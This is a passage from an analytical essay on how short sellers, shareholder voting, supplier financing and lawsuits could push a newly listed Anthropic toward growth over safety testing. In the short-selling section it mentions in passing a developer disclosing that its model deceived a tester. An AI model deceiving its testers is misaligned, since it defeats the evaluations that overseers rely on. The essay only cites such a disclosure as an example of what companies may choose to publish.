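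Karpoff and Lou started from companies that were eventually caught, so their results do not show how often short sellers bet against honest ones. Ljungqvist and Qian came closer to answering that question by studying more than 100 companies that small short sellers publicly attacked between 2006 and 2011. Existing shareholders sold after the reports, and prices fell much further when a report contained new facts than when it only reinterpreted known ones. Many of the targets were small companies with operations in China, and investors had little other reliable information about them. Large AI companies have far more analysts checking their accounts.

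In *Short and Distort* (2020), Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017 and found evidence of manipulation. Share prices typically fell and then rebounded sharply, as one would expect if the accusations were misleading. Unusual options trading around publication suggested that someone was profiting from the fall. Authors who lost credibility could start again under another name.

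This evidence applies less strongly to firms that publish under their own names, such as Kerrisdale, Culper and, until its founder disbanded it in 2025, Hindenburg, because they lose readers if they are often wrong. But a named firm can still exaggerate, since it needs shareholders to believe the report only until it closes its short position, which may be long before anyone can check the claims.

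### The conviction of Andrew Left

US prosecutors have pursued short sellers for hiding how they trade. In June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, of one count of running a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud. The jury acquitted him on four other counts, according to Wachtell Lipton's *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* (2026). The Justice Department described a $21 million scheme and said Left faced a maximum penalty of 25 years in prison. The judge set sentencing for August 31, and Left planned to appeal.

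The case concerned the gap between what Left told the public and how he traded. In one example, Left called the streaming company Roku "uninvestible" and later claimed to be watching it from the sidelines. Prosecutors said he made $700,000 that day from a short position, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*. The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* reported Left's response that nobody had accused him of lying. The law firm Fenwick agrees that the case did not depend on his research being false, and notes that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticized.

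Andrew Left's reports warned that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that he should have disclosed his intention to cover quickly. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that the judge's jury instructions borrowed a standard meant for companies' securities filings. Muddy Waters now tells readers that it intends to cover most and "possibly all" of its position once a report appears, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Kerrisdale had already gone further after Left's indictment, telling readers to assume that it shorts "lots and lots" of shares just before publication and buys them back just afterward.

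Such a disclosure is easy for a short seller to make and gives readers fair warning. The legal risk could still reduce research, because some institutions are waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to keep investing with activist short sellers. Firms with good evidence face the same uncertainty as manipulators until the courts settle how much short sellers must reveal about their trading plans.

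Regulators have made slower progress on disclosure of short positions. Large managers must publicly report their holdings each quarter, but not their short positions. In October 2023 the SEC adopted Rule 13f-2, which requires managers with large short positions to report them confidentially each month. For most listed companies, the threshold is an average position of $10 million or 2.5% of the shares. The SEC would publish only the total for each company.

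In August 2025 a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider the combined economic effects of its short-position rule and a related rule on share lending, but left both in force. That December the SEC postponed compliance with the short-position rule until January 2028. Even then, the public totals would not show whether a short seller who had published a report had already closed the position.

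### Why safety failures are a harder target

A short seller gains by exposing a false claim only if the truth lowers the share price. The expected profit from a report is roughly *qfV* − *C*, where *q* is the probability that investors believe it in time, *f* is the resulting fractional fall in the price, *V* is the value of the short position, and *C* is the cost of research, borrowing and legal advice. The table uses invented figures, including a $20 million position, a 50% chance of persuading investors, and costs of $500,000. It ignores the risk that the price rises, and including that risk would lower every result.

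| What the report exposes | Fall in price if investors believe it | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that the company overstated | 30% | $2.5 million |
| A skipped safety test that breaches a major customer contract | 10% | $500,000 |
| A skipped safety test with no commercial consequence | 2% | –$300,000 |

A developer's share price might even rise when it tests less, because it can release its models sooner. Short sellers don't factor in the danger to the public, so a test that could have prevented a catastrophe is worth no more to them than any other test until investors expect a lawsuit, a lost contract or government action.

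The Super Micro, CoreWeave, Nvidia and AMD reports all fit this pattern, since they attacked accounting, valuations or export compliance. Two prominent criticisms of Anthropic's listing also fit it, since neither was about whether the company's models were safe. Steve Eisman, another investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, complained that the October 26 prospectus gave financial results only to the end of June. According to Bao's Chinese news report, *大空头Eisman质疑Anthropic"非常刻意"隐瞒最新财报*, Eisman thought the omission was deliberate and cited data showing that quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 45%. A research firm quoted in Slashdot's *Research Firm Calls Anthropic's Upcoming IPO 'Unprecedented Test of Investor Gullibity'* (2026) valued the company at $150 billion, a tenth of its eventual offering value.

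Safety claims are also hard to investigate from outside. Hindenburg could compare Super Micro's statements with customs records, but no public register lists the tests a developer ran on an unreleased model or the results it ignored. Former employees would be the best source, as they were for Hindenburg, but confidentiality agreements may discourage them from talking. A short seller could more easily check a developer's public statements about accidents against customers' accounts and court records.

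Laws that penalize false safety claims would make it more profitable for short sellers to investigate those claims, provided the penalties were large enough. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would not move the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but a suspended government contract might. A shareholder lawsuit might also move the price, if the company had repeated the false claim in its prospectus and the shares fell when the truth came out.

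### Large targets and quieter companies

Betting against the largest developers is expensive, usually because their share prices keep rising. Borrowing fees tend to be low because index funds have plenty of shares to lend. A short seller who correctly spotted a problem in 2023 at a company whose shares then tripled before anyone else noticed would have lost twice the value of the original position. Shares in a newly listed company can be scarce and expensive to borrow. Anthropic sold only a small part of the company to the public, which probably limited the supply of shares to borrow in the first weeks.

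Short selling may also make companies less open. From 2005 to 2007, the SEC suspended a restriction on short sales for about 1,000 US companies, chosen almost at random. Yinghua Li and Liandong Zhang found in 2015 that managers at these companies responded by making their forecasts of bad news less precise and their annual reports harder to read when the news was bad. But in 2016, Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Jonathan Karpoff found from the same experiment that the companies manipulated their earnings less while short selling was easier.

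Both results should be treated cautiously because dozens of researchers reused this experiment to test different outcomes, and with so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. Davidson Heath and three colleagues showed in 2023 that many of the published findings are no longer statistically significant after a correction for this.

It is still reasonable to worry that short sellers will discourage AI companies from disclosing safety problems, because much of what developers publish about failed tests and near misses is voluntary. A company that describes in detail how its model deceived a tester gives short sellers material that a more secretive competitor withholds. If investors punish the company for it, its lawyers will probably recommend a shorter report next time. Requiring every large developer to disclose the same kinds of incidents would remove much of the advantage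 of staying quiet and give short sellers a record to check each company's claims against.

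## Which pressure would prevail at a listed frontier AI developer

Investors can't change Anthropic by voting, because the founders can outvote all other shareholders on general matters and a trust chooses most of the directors. Outside pressure therefore has to come through the company's staff, its contracts, the courts or its share price. Most of these push Anthropic to grow faster rather than to be more careful.

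### What a public share can decide at Anthropic

Class A shares, the kind Anthropic sold to the public, carry one vote each and together have 49.9% of the general vote. A company owned by seven co-founders holds the other 50.1% through a single Class F share. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' percentage. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to help insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholder pressure.

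A proposal that every Class A vote supported would still lose by 49.9% to 50.1% if the founders' share opposed it. The real gap would be wider, because some shareholders never vote. If holders cast a fraction *t* of the Class A votes, and a fraction *s* of those are in favor, total support is

49.9*ts* / (50.1 + 49.9*t*) .

If 70% of the Class A votes are cast, a proposal would receive only 41.1% support even if all of them favored it. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, and they could vote those against the proposal.

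New public investors hold only a small part of the 49.9%. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund own about a third of the company in Class N shares, which have no general vote. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, that leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering make up roughly 9% of that class and carry a little under 5% of the general vote.

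A proxy contest would be just as hopeless. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The founders have enough votes to decide all three general seats, so a hedge fund that persuaded every other shareholder would still win none. Investors had more formal power before the listing, when holders of voting preferred shares elected one director by themselves (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

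Outside votes could matter if Anthropic's seven founders disagreed. Any four of them decide how the Class F share votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no four agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a proposal that won 60% of those would win 60% overall. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. Other shareholders could then elect three directors, but the trust would still choose four.

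If Rule 14a-8 survives, investors who bought enough shares at the listing could bring a first proposal to a vote in 2028. That is a long wait at a company whose quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September 2026. The proposal would then need the following support to return in later years:

| Earlier votes on the subject | Minimum share of all votes | Class A support needed if everyone votes | Class A support needed if 70% of Class A votes are cast |
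|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Two | 15% | 30.1% | 36.5% |
| Three or more | 25% | 50.1% | 60.9% |

The proposal on training data won about a third of the outside vote at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. A proposal with the same share of the outside vote at Anthropic would be close to the minimum support needed for resubmission after its second vote and far below the minimum after its third.

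### SpaceX and Microsoft

Elon Musk, who founded and runs SpaceX, held more than 70% of its votes in the years before the listing, according to the company's filings with the US communications regulator. If he now holds more than 75%, a proposal backed by every other shareholder would still fall short of the 25% support needed to resubmit it after three votes. The offering gave new investors little voting power. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, so it sold about 4% of the company. Texas law would also let SpaceX reject proposals from shareholders with less than $1 million of shares. Since Musk votes alone, he can't deadlock with fellow founders.

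Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so either kind of investor could win a vote there, but financial investors have the easier task. ValueAct obtained a board seat with 0.8% of the shares, while the most popular AI proposal at Microsoft received only 36.2% of the vote. The large index managers, whose votes could decide either kind of contest, have supported few social proposals since 2024 but still listen to arguments about returns. An activist fund could therefore change Microsoft more than it could change Anthropic, for better or worse.

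### Pressure that needs no votes

| Channel | Pressure it mainly carries |
|---|---|
| Staff who own shares | Growth, but safety when staff object or leave |
| New capital | Growth while share prices rise, lower costs after they fall |
| Supplier financing | Growth |
| Computing commitments | Growth |
| Lawsuits | Financial or safety, depending on who sues |
| Sale of shares | Growth or lower costs |

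Employees who own shares lose money when a delay lowers the share price. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, cited in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), describes such employees as "superstakeholders" who can be expected to care more about profit than about a social mission. Anthropic's staff have not behaved quite like that. By late July 2026, 533 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved. They made up almost half of the signatories. Anthropic had filed confidentially for an IPO eight weeks earlier.

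Employees give up little by signing a statement, however, and its effect on the company was limited. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. Staff could press harder by resigning. The company has made that somewhat less attractive, since employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits.

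Investors can refuse to buy new shares, or pay less for them. In early November, after a sharp fall in technology shares, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* relayed a report that Anthropic might have to accept less than the $1.5 trillion valuation it wanted, with investors nervous about the sums going into AI. Two weeks later the company got that valuation anyway. According to Zinner, it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale alongside it. It may therefore not have to ask investors for more for some time.

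**Supplier financing.** Broadcom, which leases AI chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rate rises to 13% on notes issued during a breach. First-year interest on the full amount would be about $3.8 billion at 9% or $5.5 billion at 13%. Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The chipmaker AMD tied its $5 billion to the delivery and deployment of its chips.

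Such terms reward Anthropic for increasing its sales and installing more chips, and none of the published ones rewards it for testing a model longer. As Zinner cautions, the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. The rights can still influence decisions without a threat, because Anthropic's managers know what missing a target would cost.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Anthropic must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell, so the commitments make every delay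 in releasing one more expensive.

Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Shareholders could sue to defend either their financial interests or the public benefit, since the duty covers both. Winning would be hard, because the law protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

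Enforcing the trust agreement is much more expensive. To sue, an outside investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the case, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). If there are about 12 billion Class A shares, that stake would be about as large as the whole offering and cost roughly $100 billion. A safety group that believed the trustees had neglected their mission would have to rely on someone else to sue.

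**Sale of shares.** Investors who dislike Anthropic's decisions can sell. Widespread selling would make it more expensive to pay staff in shares, as Meta found in 2022. Sales prompted by disagreements over safety would have the same effect only if other investors did not buy at nearly the same price. Weak voting rights have not kept buyers away from technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology IPOs with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. This doesn't show that founder control raises returns, because founders with strong companies may find it easier to demand extra votes.

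### Campaigns against the listing

SOC Investment Group, the union-backed organization that had opposed some of Amazon's directors, began its campaign before Anthropic's shares were publicly traded. In September it urged the company to delay its listing over safety concerns, according to *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. On October 21, it asked Goldman Sachs, one of the two lead banks, to postpone the offering. It made the same request to Morgan Stanley, the other lead bank, and to JP Morgan. On November 10, it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

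The banks were a sensible target for SOC. A private company has no public shareholders to persuade, but it needs banks to sell its shares, and they could have delayed the sale. However, banks earn their fees by completing the sale, and SOC lost its best leverage when Anthropic began trading nine days after the letter to investors.

Critics with financial objections also failed to stop the offering. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, argued that workers, retail investors and retirees would bear the losses if Anthropic couldn't pay its bills. He pointed to the company's huge spending commitments and unaudited financial results for 2026.

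On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers objected to Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) describes critics who accuse the company of retreating from its promises on regulation. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter.

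Investors appear to have given these warnings little weight. The shares rose 17% on their first day and closed the next at $88.91. They briefly fell below $83 within a week, but stood about 45% above that level on December 4, Fortune reported. Even a fall in the price would have been weak evidence that investors took the warnings seriously, because AI shares in general were falling that autumn. The first quarterly lists of holdings that could show whether an activist fund has bought in are due in mid-February 2027.

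### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, describe Anthropic's trustees as "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' profits. They found only two other companies, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that combined such guardians with investors who could expect to lose money from the mission.

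When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission, but kept control of operations and finances. The two sides settled their conflicts in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the independent board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

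Several US states then sold their Unilever securities, customers organized boycotts, and an activist investor intervened. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and that its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians had harmed investors and also brought about the sales they wanted to end.

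The activist was Trian, which had earlier campaigned at DuPont. Trian also had ordinary financial reasons to invest. Unilever's shares had lagged for years, and Trian's stake became public in January 2022, days after Unilever gave up on a £50 billion bid for a consumer health business that its shareholders disliked. The ice cream dispute probably strengthened the case for a campaign, but it cannot fully explain Trian's arrival or the loss of market value.

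A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends the independent board. It credits Ben & Jerry's with helping to restore voting rights to more than 1.5 million people in Florida and with improving conditions for farm workers, and blames the owners for dismantling a model that worked. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the board pursued its mission successfully while doing so did Unilever little harm, and it lost much of its power after the harm grew.

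Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Altman returned within days, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Two failures are too few to show how often guardians fail, especially since one was at an ice cream company rather than an AI developer. Fried disclosed past work as an expert witness in private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

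Trian could win a seat on Unilever's board because no founder controlled the parent company's votes, but a fund could not do the same at Anthropic. The trust's power does have a limit, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch." When they wrote in May 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule them. Outside investors could still influence such a dispute by selling their shares. If a decision by the trust's directors cut the share price in half, the people able to overrule the trust would be among those who lost the most money.

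### Why financial pressure might prevail

The argument that money will win at Anthropic has five premises:

1. The company has promised its suppliers far more money than it has.
2. It can keep those promises only if revenue grows quickly or investors provide more capital.
3. Both depend on releasing better models at least as fast as competitors do.
4. Careful testing sometimes delays a release, and much of its benefit goes to people who own no shares.
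5. Nobody who wants a delay can impose it on those who want growth.

If all five are true, Anthropic will usually choose growth when growth and safety conflict.

The first premise is correct. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October. That and the $117 billion from the share sales cover a little over a quarter of the $895.4 billion. The second premise holds over the life of the contracts, which Rijo puts at up to two decades. It doesn't hold for the next year, because the money from the share sales alone more than covers that year's payments.

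Anthropic's own prospectus supports the third premise. According to Mowshowitz, the company describes AI that helps build better AI as the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. The fourth premise holds for research on distant risks but is weaker for reliability, which customers pay for.

The fifth premise is the most doubtful, because the founders can refuse. They showed some willingness to do so in early 2026, when Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors as well. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation. The company was still private when it refused, but the founders' voting majority would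 let them make the same choice now.

That majority protects the founders' choices, including a choice to move quickly. The founders also have an unusual reason to care about the share price, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The seven founders' Class A shares were worth about $139 billion at the offering price, so the pledges came to about $112 billion. A 10% fall in the price would cut the planned gifts by $11 billion. Even a founder who wants none of the money could hesitate to delay a model if that would leave less to give to causes they care about.

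The trust could insist on caution through the directors it elects. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, which frees them from one source of pressure. But Fried and Reiter point out that this also leaves them without any incentive to pursue the mission. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

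Cash gives the founders and directors room to be careful. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delay cost it one such quarter of growth, the immediate loss would be less than 5% of what it had just raised. About $17 billion in computing bills would come due in those 90 days, but existing models would still bring in revenue. The larger danger is that customers would leave for a competitor and not return.

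The risk of a serious accident could make safety a financial matter for shareholders. Suppose an accident would cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 20%, or $300 billion, and three more months of testing would lower its probability by two percentage points. The testing is then worth $6 billion to shareholders, slightly more than the $5.4 billion of delayed revenue. This calculation leaves out most of the harm from the worst accidents, because shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. A catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage would count for at most $1.5 trillion. The calculation also requires investors to take the risk seriously before an accident happens.

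### Less spending or faster development

The funds that wrote to Meta and Alphabet in 2022 wanted lower spending. Investors in Anthropic are more likely to want faster growth, because the price they paid makes little sense without it. Revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter is about $68 billion a year, so the offering valued the company at 22 times its annual revenue. Suppose that revenue stopped growing, that Anthropic earned a profit of 30% on it, and that investors paid 25 times yearly profit:

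| Case | Yearly revenue | Profit margin | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $68 billion | 30% | $510 billion |
| No growth, lower costs | $68 billion | 40% | $680 billion |
| Revenue triples | $204 billion | 30% | $1.53 trillion |

Even large cost cuts leave Anthropic worth less than half of its offering value, but tripling its revenue justifies that value. As long as investors believe that revenue can grow this much, a fund that asked the company to train fewer models would get little support from other shareholders.

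That could change if growth slowed or the market fell further. An investor looking for savings would probably start with computing. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented on short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Capacity rented on short notice costs much more than capacity under long contracts. By comparison, a thousand safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion over a full year.

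Cost pressure of this kind might help safety by accident, because a developer with less computing power trains new models more slowly, which gives its researchers more time to study the ones it has. Growth pressure has the opposite effect, since it rewards selling a model sooner after training it. But Anthropic can't easily cancel its long-term contracts. If it ran short of cash, it would first have to cut spending on short-term capacity and staff, and research that no customer is waiting for would be easy to cut.

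Growth pressure matters most in decisions about individual models. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate, according to Sharma. The board and the trust need to give explicit approval only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to risks other developers already create. Anthropic warned in its November prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which would trigger additional safety rules. The executives who apply those rules will also have to answer investors' questions about the next quarter's revenue.
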